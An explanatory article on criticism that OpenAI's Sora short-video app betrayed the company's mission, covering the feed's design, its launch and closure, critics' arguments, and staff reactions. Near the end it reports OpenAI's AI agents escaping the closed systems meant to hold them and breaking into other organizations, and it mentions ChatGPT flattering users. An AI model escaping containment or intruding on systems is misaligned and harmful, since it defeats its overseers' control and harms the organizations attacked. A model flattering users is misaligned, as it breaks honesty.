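# Criticism of OpenAI's Sora app as a departure from its stated mission

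## OpenAI's mission and the Sora app

Sora was a social app for short AI-generated videos. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 and closed it on 26 April 2026. Users typed a description, received a short clip with sound, and posted it to a TikTok-style feed. The app drew complaints about deepfakes and copyright, and also about its fit with OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI says its mission is to make sure that very powerful AI turns out well for everyone, and outside critics called building an entertainment feed a betrayal of that mission. Some OpenAI researchers voiced unease in public, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the decision.

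### The mission

OpenAI's mission, as stated in its public Charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a human to qualify. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is harder to test.

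OpenAI's mission statement specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. It promises to avoid uses of "AI or AGI" that harm humanity, so the commitment covers current systems as well as future ones. It says its primary fiduciary duty (the obligation to put another party's interests first) is to humanity. It expects to need a great deal of money, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit.

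OpenAI's Charter does not mention video, social media or consumer products, so both sides of the Sora dispute can cite it, whatever its legal force. Defenders can point to its acknowledgment that the mission will take substantial resources. In the passage on AI's effects before AGI, OpenAI also says it will strive to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise", and critics can ask how a video feed fits that description.

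OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. Two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that the subsidiary would let them raise more capital for building safe AGI and distributing its benefits. Its large consumer business began with ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and passed 100 million users within two months (Thurrott, 2025). In the week of the Sora launch, OpenAI also completed a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion, which made it the world's most valuable startup, according to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*. Four weeks later, on 28 October 2025, the company reorganized. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit took the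 name OpenAI Foundation. The two have the same mission, but the Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the deal closed, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

### The app as a user met it

At launch, the Sora app was available only by invitation, on iPhones, in the United States and Canada. Each person admitted could invite four friends, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite*. OpenAI wanted people to join with others, and in its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora team described the app as something to use with friends. Making clips was free, within limits that depended on how much computing power OpenAI had available. Ordinary clips were ten seconds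 long and fairly low resolution. ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could make longer, higher-resolution clips.

The app opened to a personalized feed of other people's clips. By default the feed was weighted towards accounts the user followed or interacted with, but users could change what it showed by typing an instruction in plain language. They could also remix a clip they liked by generating a new version with a different character, setting or joke, and popular clips became running gags that many people added to.

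The app's distinguishing feature was the cameo, which put a consenting person's face and voice into generated scenes. Users recorded a short video with audio in the app, which OpenAI used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. They could then appear in any scene the model could generate and decide who else could use their likeness. Engadget reported that the app treated the person shown as a "co-owner" of the clip, who could delete it or block further remixes. The app did not allow videos of public figures unless they had uploaded their own likeness and given permission. Altman uploaded his and let everyone use it. Generated videos of him soon appeared throughout the feed, including one that showed him shoplifting computer chips from a Target store.

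OpenAI has since replaced the word "cameo" with "characters" in its launch announcement. Cameo, a company that sells short personalized videos by celebrities, sued over the name, and a California judge ruled in its favor at a preliminary stage, according to Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'*.

### How a recommendation feed works

A recommendation feed picks a few items for each user from a pool far too large to browse. It starts from signals, which are records of what people have done. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists fairly typical ones: the user's own posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes; the user's rough location; the clip's existing views and likes; its author's follower count and record; and whether the clip had violated a safety rule. OpenAI could also use a user's ChatGPT history, which is less typical, unless the user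 turned that off.

From these signals a statistical model estimates how the user would respond to each candidate clip. It might put the chance that this person watches to the end at 60%, and the chance of a remix at 2%. The system then combines the estimates into a single score, in the simplest case by a weighted sum:

score = (weight on watching × chance of watching) + (weight on remixing × chance of remixing) + …

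It sorts the clips by score and shows the highest-scoring ones. It then uses what the user does next as a signal when it scores clips again.

The weights can change which clip ranks first. In a made-up example, clip A has a 60% chance of a full viewing and a 2% chance of a remix, while clip B has 30% and 10%. If the two responses count equally, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.40, so A comes first. If a remix counts five times as much as a viewing, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.80, so B comes first, even though the predictions about the user are the same. OpenAI said it favored creation over passive scrolling, but it published the signals without the weights, so an outsider could not check the claim from the description alone.

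Feeds like Sora's had a poor reputation well before the app launched. Most large ones rely on advertising, so companies make more money when people watch longer. This encourages engagement optimization, which means rewarding whatever keeps people watching, liking or coming back. But what holds people's attention can differ from what they would choose on reflection, and a system trained on behavior learns only the first. OpenAI itself listed "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" as concerns in its announcement. Doomscrolling is compulsive scrolling, typically through upsetting material. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results it gets, and "sloptimized" is a pun on "slop", a pejorative for cheaply made, low-value AI content. The Sora team blamed many problems with other apps on business models that reward decisions at odds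 with users' wellbeing.

Others doubted that any feed of this type could be wholesome. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, described the app as TikTok's formula with the last traces of human agency removed. Jose Marichal, a political scientist at California Lutheran University, raised a more political worry in an interview for the Associated Press's launch report. He found the videos compelling because they looked realistic while showing implausible things, but he saw a danger if such clips dominated what people see, since citizens need mostly reliable information to govern themselves. These arguments about incentives and democracy don't measure harm, but they explain why the feed met distrust on its first day, before anyone outside the company had much evidence about how it behaved.

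### Launch and closure

Meta released a feed of AI videos before OpenAI did. It began rolling out Vibes on 25 September 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Meta unveils new AI video feed Vibes* (2025). Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) described a feed in the Meta AI app and on the web where people could generate a video from scratch or remix an existing one, add music, and share the result to Instagram or Facebook. Meta said the feed would grow more personalized over time. Vibes closely resembled Sora but had no equivalent of the cameo. The Associated Press report *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025) noted that both companies had designed their feeds to recommend videos based on what people had already engaged with.

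Appfigures, a firm that estimates app installs, put Sora's downloads at about 164,000 in the first two days. That figure is probably too low, because Appfigures later raised its estimate for the first day from 56,000 to about 110,000, of which some 69,300 were in the United States, according to BusinessGhana's *Sora saw half a million installs*. Platformer found the app in third place in the US App Store the week of its launch, behind Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It soon took first place, as 9to5Mac noted in an update.

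OpenAI reported an even higher count on 9 October, when Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that the app had reached a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT. BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025) compared this with tracking data that showed only 627,000 downloads after a full week, against 606,000 for ChatGPT's iPhone app in its first week. The figures all indicate a very strong start but differ widely. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because anyone in the launch countries could install the app and then wait for an invitation.

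The main dates are these:

- 30 September 2025: OpenAI releases the Sora 2 model and the Sora app together.
- 6 October 2025: OpenAI opens Sora 2 to outside developers, a date that TechInformed took from the company's changelog.
- 4 November 2025: The Android version arrives. It drew an estimated 470,000 installs on its first day across seven markets, helped by the end of invitations in the largest ones, according to Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora’s launch on Android launch leaps ahead*.
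- 24 March 2026: OpenAI announces that it will discontinue Sora.
- 26 April 2026: OpenAI closes the app and its web version, the date given in OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.
- 24 September 2026: OpenAI ends developers' access to the Sora 2 models.

The March farewell announcement seems to have come abruptly. According to TechInformed's chronology, OpenAI added longer clips and higher resolution to the developer version on 12 March and a video editor to the app on 19 March, five days before the announcement. The company cited its need to focus and the growing demand for computing power.

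### The model and the app

OpenAI used the name "Sora" for both a line of video models and a social app. It previewed the first model in February 2024, opened it to paying ChatGPT customers that December, and followed it with Sora 2. The app launched in September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the release, described a video and audio generator that would be available through a website, the app, and later an API, which lets developers build the model into their own software.

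Much of what people argued about existed only in the app, not in OpenAI's API for developers. A programmer who used the API sent a text prompt and got back a video file, with no feed to scroll. The API also had no equivalent of the app's cameos. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, the system rejected requests to generate real people and blocked uploads of human likenesses unless a customer had arranged special access.

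OpenAI also presented Sora 2 as research. Its announcement described the model as a step in world simulation, which means training video models to predict how physical scenes unfold. OpenAI hoped that later systems could use that understanding to act in the real world. The team said that earlier models tended to distort physics to satisfy the prompt, so a missed basketball shot might still jump into the hoop, while in Sora 2 the ball bounced off the backboard. The team conceded that the model still made many mistakes.

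Many critics admired the Sora 2 model but wished OpenAI had never built the app. The accusation that OpenAI had abandoned its mission was mostly about the app's feed, though the model also caused concern. Platformer reported that the model's realism impressed users but also frightened them because it made deepfakes easy, and that worry applies wherever people can use the model.

When OpenAI closed the app, it again distinguished the product from the research. A spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*) that the research team would continue working on world simulation to advance robotics. The model may also return as a commercial product. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on an effort to bring it back. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, described talks to hand Sora to a new company that would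 turn it into a tool for professional filmmakers. The company's founders include Peebles and the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it.

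## The outside critics' case against the launch

Much of the early hostility to the Sora app was about taste. Complaints about slop were the most common replies to OpenAI's announcement on X, according to Platformer, and the most-liked one read "Finally, pure slop." The charge that the app betrayed OpenAI's mission is a separate one, and critics gave at least four reasons for it. Some thought the app took people and computing power away from science, and some thought it would leave its users worse off. Others read the launch as a sign that OpenAI no longer expected AGI soon, or predicted that a company running a feed would end up prioritizing it. These arguments depend on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

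### Diversion: entertainment instead of science

The best-known version of the diversion argument was a joke, widely shared on X, in which Altman asked for "7 trillion dollars and 10GW to cure cancer" and two weeks later launched "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads". Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman replied that OpenAI needed capital and that almost all of its research effort still went to AGI.

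Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, drew the same contrast between using AI to cure cancer and using it to make a lot of videos of people breaking glass bridges. He didn't want the law to stop anyone from making money from low-quality content. He thought that some people will do so in a free society, and that this was fine on one level but "really not fine" on another. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Makes Brain Rot. It Could Be Huge*, started with electricity, writing that Americans who live beside data centers could now see what their higher utility bills were paying for. Walsh (2025), who edits Vox's Future Perfect section, criticized the app there in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 is an unholy abomination*.

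The argument has two premises. The first is that OpenAI's staff and chips are scarce, so any used for the app were unavailable for other work. The second is that this other work would have been science, or at least something that does more for humanity than a video feed.

The premise that computing power was scarce is hard to dispute. OpenAI tied the number of free clips to the computing power it had available, and it cited demand for computing power when it closed the app.

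The premise about science is weaker. After the closure, OpenAI wanted its staff to concentrate on enterprise services and coding, according to Fast Company's *Sora never understood what makes social media work*, and its head of applications had reportedly called competing with TikTok a "side quest". That remark supports the critics, since it comes close to an admission that the app was a distraction. But the work that took priority was competing with Anthropic for business customers, not curing cancer. Good coding tools probably help research more than a feed of comic videos does, so the switch was likely an improvement by the critics' own standard, though a much smaller one than the joke implied.

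OpenAI's defenders can also deny that Sora 2 was a diversion. OpenAI had presented the model as research into world simulation, and in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the Sora team hoped that simulators might one day run scientific experiments. If they are right, training a video model is itself a contribution to science. This argument defends the model but gives much weaker support to the app, because a lab can train a video model without building a social network and paying to generate clips for everyone who joins. To justify the app this way, OpenAI would have to show that the app brought in money or data that the research needed.

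### Harm: a feed that leaves people worse off

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was delighted with the Sora 2 model but appalled by the social network built around it. He argued that short videos chosen by an algorithm are much worse than television for people of any age, and he expected generated clips to be even worse if OpenAI tuned the feed for the usual measures of engagement. His criticism did not cover clips that people choose for themselves or watch in a curated playlist. Concluding that the app betrays OpenAI's mission requires a further premise, that a product which leaves its users worse off can't be part of benefiting humanity. OpenAI's Charter gives this premise some support, because in it the company promises to avoid harmful uses of AI as well as AGI.

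Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, called the app "the worst of social media and AI". He said OpenAI had designed it to be addictive and filled it with nothing but slop. He also objected that the company had trained the model on other people's videos without permission. That complaint concerns harm to the people who made the videos, so it would stand even if every user enjoyed the app.

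Sora could also harm people who never installed it, since its clips soon spread to TikTok and Instagram. In NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025), Aaron Rodericks, the head of trust and safety at the social network Bluesky, warned that a fabricated rumor about an immigrant or a politician could now come with believable video. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, was less afraid of one deepfake swinging an election than of "a baseline erosion of trust". Once convincing fakes are common, a powerful person caught on camera can also dismiss the real recording as fake, which disinformation researchers call the liar's dividend. Mowshowitz is fairly relaxed about deepfakes because he thinks people's appetite for misinformation matters more than the supply, but within days of the launch he noticed that he had stopped assuming videos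 on his timeline were real.

The usual reply to this criticism is that it is a moral panic. The pseudonymous poster roon, who has a large following among AI researchers, said so at the time. The critic Neil Postman had argued in the 1980s that television was corrupting public life, and roon broadly agreed with him that video is worse for a civilization than text. But roon wasn't sure that short clips were much worse than being glued to a television, or that AI slop was worse than the human kind.

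Mowshowitz answered that television is the best example of a moral panic that turned out to be mostly correct. He listed critics' old warnings that television would make people violent, make them passive and dull their minds, crowd out other activities, and let advertisers manipulate children. He thought the warning about violence was wrong and the others basically right, though he granted that television had brought a lot of good and that he watches plenty of it. He also acknowledged that the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, complicates the claim about dulled minds.

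Mowshowitz's answer weakens the lazy version of the moral-panic reply. Past worries about television, novels or recorded music are not evidence about short video unless somebody also checks how those worries turned out. But his answer shows only that a panic can be right, and the evidence that this one is right is poor. He admitted that nobody has a controlled experiment on short video and that its effect is therefore unmeasured.

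Yglesias was just as frank about the weakness of his evidence. In Slow Boring's *More streaming video is bad*, he discussed a study in the medical journal JAMA which found that preteens whose social media use grew between the ages of nine and 13 had lower literacy and did worse on a range of cognitive tests. He told readers that the methods were weak. The researchers had only observed the children, so genes or family income could explain the pattern, and a skeptic would have no reason to change their mind. Yglesias believed the conclusion anyway, partly because he thought nobody in 1995 would have found it hard to say whether children of that age should watch far more television. By August 2026 he had widened the complaint. The subtitle of *The real reason nobody feels good about technological progress* (Yglesias, 2026) describes the internet as a small miracle that people mostly use to watch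 short videos.

Even if short video is harmful in general, the harm Sora does depends on what its users would otherwise have been doing. Fortune (2025) described the app as a bid for the attention of people already watching TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Half an hour on Sora does more harm if it replaces sleep or homework than if it replaces TikTok, in which case the harm is probably very small. Nobody has published figures on which was more common.

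The technology analyst Ben Thompson at first doubted that the app would last, but later presented a more hopeful view of what people did in it. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he quoted an early investor in Vine, an older short-video app, who saw Sora as more about creation than consumption. The investor had once hoped that Vine would do for video what Instagram's filters did for photography, by making ordinary people feel they were good enough to post. He thought Sora might let everyone be a TikTok creator. A summary in Stratechery's *User-Prompted Video* gives Thompson's conclusion that if the app was really unlocking creativity, that was good for humanity and bad for Meta. Mowshowitz didn't believe it was. He pointed to Thompson's own rule of thumb, that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or share and 1% create, and predicted that people would stop making videos once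 they noticed that only five others had watched.

Mowshowitz's view held up better. Axios, citing TechCrunch, reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026, though downloads measure new users and don't show how many existing users were still making clips. New Statesman (2025) had already found both Vibes and Sora too dull to be addictive, and its reviewer kept giving up on the feed to read a book. If most people felt that way, the app can't have done its viewers much harm. But that is a weak defense of the launch, because OpenAI built the app hoping people would want it.

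### Revealed belief: what the launch says about AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at the University of Cambridge, asked why OpenAI would spend staff time and intellectual energy on the app if it expected AGI "within the current Presidency", which ends in January 2029. On this view, a company that thought it had about three years to prepare for the most important technology in history would have more important work to do than helping people put their friends in videos, so OpenAI's conduct would be a better guide to its beliefs than its statements.

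Newport took this thought further, recalling that Altman had recently compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test and had predicted in a 2021 essay that software would do more and more of the work people now do. A company that still believed this, Newport argued, wouldn't be trying to make quick money from advertisements next to deepfakes or considering an adults-only ChatGPT that could write erotica. He thought the app's survival was somewhat irrelevant, and concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars and then realized that its technology, though "very cool and powerful", could not transform the world all at once.

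Newport's argument has more steps than Ó hÉigeartaigh's question, so it could be wrong in more places. He uses the launch to infer what OpenAI's leaders believed, and then uses those beliefs to infer what the technology could do.

The inference about belief is a matter of probability, and a little arithmetic shows how strong it is:

odds after the launch = odds before × (chance of launching if OpenAI expected AGI soon ÷ chance of launching if it did not)

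Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI really expected AGI within a few years. If a company with that expectation had a 20% chance of launching such an app, and a company without it had a 60% chance, the launch should lower the observer's estimate to 25%. If the two chances were 50% and 60%, the estimate should fall only to about 45%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how likely a company expecting AGI would be to launch such an app. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Newport assume it would almost never do so. Yet such a company would also expect to need enormous amounts of computing power very soon, and so would have an unusually urgent need for money. That makes the launch less surprising than they supposed, and weaker evidence that OpenAI doesn't expect AGI soon. Large companies also start projects that their leaders don't consider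 central, and the "side quest" remark suggests that Sora was one of them.

The blogger Andy Masley gave a different reply to the step from belief to capability, though he wasn't answering Newport in particular. He was writing against people who concluded from the silliness of the videos that AI was a wasteful fad. In *Slop implies capability*, Masley asked them to watch the hooves in a generated clip of a horse on skateboards. Nobody had programmed the model with the laws of physics or the gait of a horse, but it had learned rough versions of both from huge quantities of video, well enough to fool a viewer. Chatbots are built on the same basic design, the transformer, and Masley argued that a method able to find patterns this subtle would surely find useful ones elsewhere, for instance in weather forecasting.

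A commenter under the post pointed out a gap in Masley's argument. Many different drawings of a crab are acceptable, and a video only has to look right, but an equation may have exactly one solution. A system that is good at the first kind of task isn't necessarily good at the second. The objection is logically sound, and in October 2025 it was a reasonable ground for doubting how far the argument went.

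The behavior of OpenAI's models over the following year bears directly on the commenter's argument. *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (Wright, 2026) described a company that had spent months dealing with reports of its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, escaping the closed systems meant to hold them and breaking into other organizations. These incidents were alarming, and nobody would call them a benefit to humanity. But they were also the kind of feat the commenter thought could not be predicted from video, because breaking into a computer system takes a series of steps that work, and approximately correct steps fail. In the same week, OpenAI introduced a line of agents meant to serve as round-the-clock assistants.

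So if Newport meant that OpenAI had reached the limits of its technology, he was wrong. His narrower claim, that there would be no new world "all at once", is harder to test, and well-informed people still disagreed about it in the winter. In February 2026 Yglesias complained of writer's block, because it is hard to write well with no idea whether everything is about to change. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, written before the agents' break-ins came to light, replied that AI would matter more than Bitcoin but that he saw no evidence that it was rapidly and totally overturning society.

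None of this shows what OpenAI's leaders privately expected in September 2025, since a company can overestimate or underestimate its own technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh's question therefore still has some force as a criticism of their priorities, though it is a poor test of what they believed. If they did expect AGI within a few years, the time they gave to a side quest is harder to excuse.

### Incentives: a company steered by its feed

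In *Can OpenAI build a social network?*, Read thought the most important thing about Sora was that it had a feed. He explained the feed's appeal by comparing OpenAI with Meta. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, within reach of Facebook, but OpenAI expected revenue of about $12.7 billion for 2025, while Meta had taken in $164 billion the year before. The difference is largely advertising. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a feed is a proven way to earn money from them. Read suggested that if ChatGPT had grown more slowly, OpenAI might have been content to sell subscriptions.

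Critics worry that once a company's advertising revenue depends on viewing time, a manager who increases that time will look successful, while one who proposes a limit on late-night scrolling will have to explain the lost income. After a few years, the company depends on the feed, and decisions that would be good for users but reduce viewing time become very hard to make. This can happen without anyone being greedy or dishonest, so OpenAI's good intentions at the launch do not answer the argument, and neither do its published promises about ranking, which Mowshowitz doubted would last.

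Altman had said something similar in a podcast that June, quoted by Zeff (2025) in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push*. He spoke of "the big misalignment of social media", by which feed algorithms kept users on the site by giving them what they seemed to want in the moment, and had bad effects on society that nobody intended. Zeff pointed to a precedent at OpenAI, where ChatGPT had begun flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, which the company said was an unintended result of how it had trained the model. Zeff also asked when OpenAI would ever turn down a chance to make money because it conflicted with the mission. A former employee who spoke to NPR expected rivalry between companies to have the same effect as advertising, with each bending its rules to keep up.

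This forecast depends on OpenAI coming to rely on the feed for its income. Read explained why that might never happen. OpenAI paid to generate Sora's videos, so the app's costs grew with its popularity, whereas TikTok's users make videos at their own expense and the company spends almost nothing to store and show one more. Newport noticed the same problem, and added that TikTok is cheap enough to run that it can pay its creators. The New Statesman's reviewer predicted that advertisers and addictive design would come to Sora and Vibes, but also that both apps would probably fail.

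OpenAI closed the app within seven months, before it could become an important source of income, so the forecast was never tested. The closure shouldn't count against the forecast, because shutting down an expensive feed shows very little about how a company would treat a lucrative one. A better objection is that the argument may reverse cause and effect. Three former employees told NPR they weren't surprised by the launch, given how much investors wanted another success like ChatGPT. If they are right, commercial pressure was influencing OpenAI before it had a feed, and helped produce Sora.

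### If the app had made money, or done no harm

Most of the diversion argument would not have applied if Sora had made a profit, because OpenAI could have bought more computing power for science than the videos used. Some of the complaint would have remained, because skilled researchers and engineers are harder to hire than chips are to buy, and they would still have spent months of 2025 on the app. OpenAI could easily have answered Ó hÉigeartaigh's question by saying that the app was paying for AGI, although that answer strictly depends on the profit it expected when it decided to launch. The harm argument would have been just as strong, because people would presumably have watched a profitable Sora for longer, and the profits would have made the app far harder for OpenAI to give up, as the critics of its incentives feared.

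Even if Sora were harmless, the diversion argument would still hold, because a harmless app uses as many chips as a harmful one. The argument from revealed belief would also hold, because it doesn't depend on the videos being bad for anyone. Mowshowitz would have to withdraw his main objection. Newton-Rex would have to withdraw part of his, but could still say that OpenAI owed something to the people whose videos it had used. A harmless first year would prove little about the incentives argument, because the app had yet to carry advertising, but ten harmless years with advertising would be a serious problem for it.

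## What OpenAI's researchers and former staff said

A few current and former OpenAI employees posted about Sora on X around the time of the launch, and some of them sounded uneasy. Maxwell Zeff's TechCrunch report of 1 October 2025 collected several of the posts under a headline that fairly described staff as grappling with the company's move into social media. A podcast episode that discussed some of the same people, *Sora 2 and the Brainrot Rebellion* (2025), overstated the dissent in its title. The two current employees who admitted to worries also praised the product, and neither publicly asked OpenAI to withdraw it. The bluntest opposition came from a researcher who had already left and was recruiting for another company.

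### Employees with doubts

John Hallman worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous collection of data. He wrote that AI-based feeds were "scary", and said of first hearing that OpenAI was releasing Sora 2, "I won't deny that I felt some concern." *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge, also quotes this remark. Hallman still thought the team had done as good a job as it could of designing a positive experience, and he said OpenAI would do its best to make sure that AI helped humanity.

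Hallman's wording suggests that he heard about the decision but had no part in it, as one would expect of someone who trains models and doesn't run products. He worried about what the feed might do to people, so he was closest to the critics who objected to the app as harmful. He didn't complain that the app took chips away from science or accuse OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, said he felt a similar mix of "worry and excitement". He found Sora 2 technically amazing, but thought it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of deepfakes and of other social media apps. According to Field, he also wrote that there are limits to what a company can know before it releases something.

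If nobody can learn how a feed affects people until people use it, a careful release with close monitoring may be the only way to find out. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive systems so that society and the company can learn from their use, relies on this reasoning. But someone who expects the harm to be large could treat the same ignorance as a reason to keep the feed very small, or not to launch it at all. Barak objected to declaring success early, though he didn't argue for holding the app back. He was right to object, because in the first days nobody had the data to tell whether the design had worked.

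Both men gave conditional support. Hallman approved of the launch because he trusted the design, while Barak wanted to see results first.

### Employees who defended it

Roon, who also worked at OpenAI, thought the alarm about short video was a moral panic. But in another post, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* (2025), roon called an AI video feed "a worse product" than one that mixes human and machine-made clips. This criticism applies to Sora, which showed only generated video, but it concerns quality rather than ethics. Downloads fell over the following winter, which is consistent with the criticism.

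Bill Peebles, Thomas Dimson and Rohan Sahai, who built Sora, defended it more fully in their interview with Sequoia Capital. They argued for releasing the technology now so that society could adapt to it. Like Barak, they assumed that some things can only be learned through use, but they were more confident about what should follow. Their argument is stronger for the model than for the app, because people can get used to the existence of realistic fake video by seeing it anywhere, without a personalized feed of it.

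### Former employees

Rohan Pandey was the only named former employee to reject the app outright. He writes on his website that he helped train GPT-5-class models at OpenAI and now works on "teaching machines to do science" at Periodic Labs. The day after Sora's launch, *Building an AI Physicist* (Midha, Fedus and Cubuk, 2025) introduced that startup and its plan to automate discovery in the hard sciences. Fedus, one of its founders, had been OpenAI's vice president of post-training research, and Cubuk had led materials science and chemistry research at Google DeepMind.

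Pandey's post, which *Sora 2 and the Brainrot Rebellion* quoted at length, described "two visions of humanity's future with AI". One was an infinite TikTok-style slop machine. The other was AI that would speed up fundamental science and raise civilization to the first level of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. Pandey invited anyone who preferred the second to join Periodic Labs.

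This is the diversion argument, and it deserves some weight because Pandey knew how OpenAI trained its models. But his statement was also a job advertisement for Periodic Labs, which was competing with OpenAI for the same few researchers and stood to gain if they came to see their employer as a maker of silly videos. That doesn't make Pandey wrong, and he may well have joined the startup because he believed what he wrote. But as a recruiter, he had good reason not to mention that one company could run a video app and do science as well, which OpenAI said it was doing.

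Ryan Lowe gave the most detailed answer. He had helped lead the OpenAI alignment team that produced InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT trained on people's ratings to follow instructions. That experience is relevant because, when a feed learns from users' reactions, it is similarly hard to distinguish what people value from what they merely respond to.

Lowe was responding to principles that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had published with the launch in *Sora 2*. Altman admitted to "some trepidation" about addiction and bullying, and promised that OpenAI would optimize for long-term satisfaction. He wrote that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service.

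Lowe called the list fascinating and said it made him more optimistic. He thought OpenAI would deserve praise if it kept its promises, especially the one to close the app. At a minimum, he wanted the company to be open about its user-satisfaction data over time. He wrote that market forces prevent most social media companies from keeping promises like these, but that OpenAI might resist for a while because Sora was "more of a side business".

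OpenAI neither fully kept nor clearly broke its promise. It discontinued Sora, but apparently without ever applying Altman's test. It announced the closure six days before the first users could have looked back on six months with the app, and it did not cite unhappy users as a reason. It also doesn't seem to have published the satisfaction data that Lowe asked for. Mowshowitz had expected the company to run a survey after six months and withhold the results if they were bad, but the early closure makes it impossible to say whether that was too cynical.

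Lowe's remark about a side business also complicates the critics' forecast that OpenAI would end up putting its feed first. As long as Sora was small, OpenAI was free to put its users' wellbeing ahead of viewing time. But Altman also hoped the app would make money, and the more it made, the less free OpenAI would have been to do so.

Two other former employees said less about the app itself. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, expected people to use the technology for both good and bad purposes.

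In January, Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left the company and called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble". His comment on AI-generated media was milder and much narrower, and it did not address OpenAI's mission. He thought the world had probably "declared victory too early" in deciding that fears about AI and elections were overblown. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4o's image generator only after the 2024 election, and that people promptly used it for propaganda. His warning applies to any realistic video model, including Sora 2, whether or not it is part of a social network.

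Former OpenAI employees who spoke anonymously to NPR in October were divided. One thought it was legitimate to fear that OpenAI's protections would weaken over time. Another, an engineer, called the launch the right business decision even if it contributed to the collapse of a shared sense of reality. "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have," the engineer said.

The engineer had a point, because Meta's Vibes came out first. But according to NPR, personalized AI clips didn't become widely popular until OpenAI's app, so OpenAI probably hastened at least some of the effect. The argument is also uncomfortable for a company with OpenAI's mission, because it would justify releasing almost any harmful product that a competitor was already working on.

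### How far the posts count as evidence

Employees choose whether to post about their employer, and those who like a product usually find it easier to say so. Suppose that of 1,000 employees, 200 opposed the launch, 500 had mixed feelings and 300 were enthusiastic. If one in 200 opponents, one in 100 of those with mixed feelings and one in 20 enthusiasts posted, readers would see one hostile post, five mixed ones and 15 cheerful ones. Fewer than one post in 20 would be hostile, even though a fifth of the staff opposed the launch. The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably isn't unusual.

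Veylan Solmira, a commenter from outside OpenAI, found it disturbing that top researchers seemed to have no problem with sharing endless clips and could only say "isn't this neat". Employees choose whether to post, so that impression could arise even if many had private doubts. Reporters select in the opposite direction, because a worried employee is more newsworthy than a happy one. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. The posts therefore don't establish what share of OpenAI's staff had doubts, or that most employees shared Hallman's view.

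These statements are still useful evidence because employees have reasons to withhold doubts that don't apply to praise. Criticizing a launch may annoy colleagues who spent months on it and managers who decide on promotions, and employees who own shares also stand to gain if the product does well. Hallman's description of AI feeds as scary is therefore probably better evidence than his compliments to the team, which he might have offered out of politeness anyway.

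Hallman and Barak posted about their unease with a major launch under their own names within about a day, and there is no sign that OpenAI punished either of them. That makes it less likely that the company suppressed all disagreement. But their criticism was gentle and came with praise, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated an employee who publicly called the app a betrayal of humanity.

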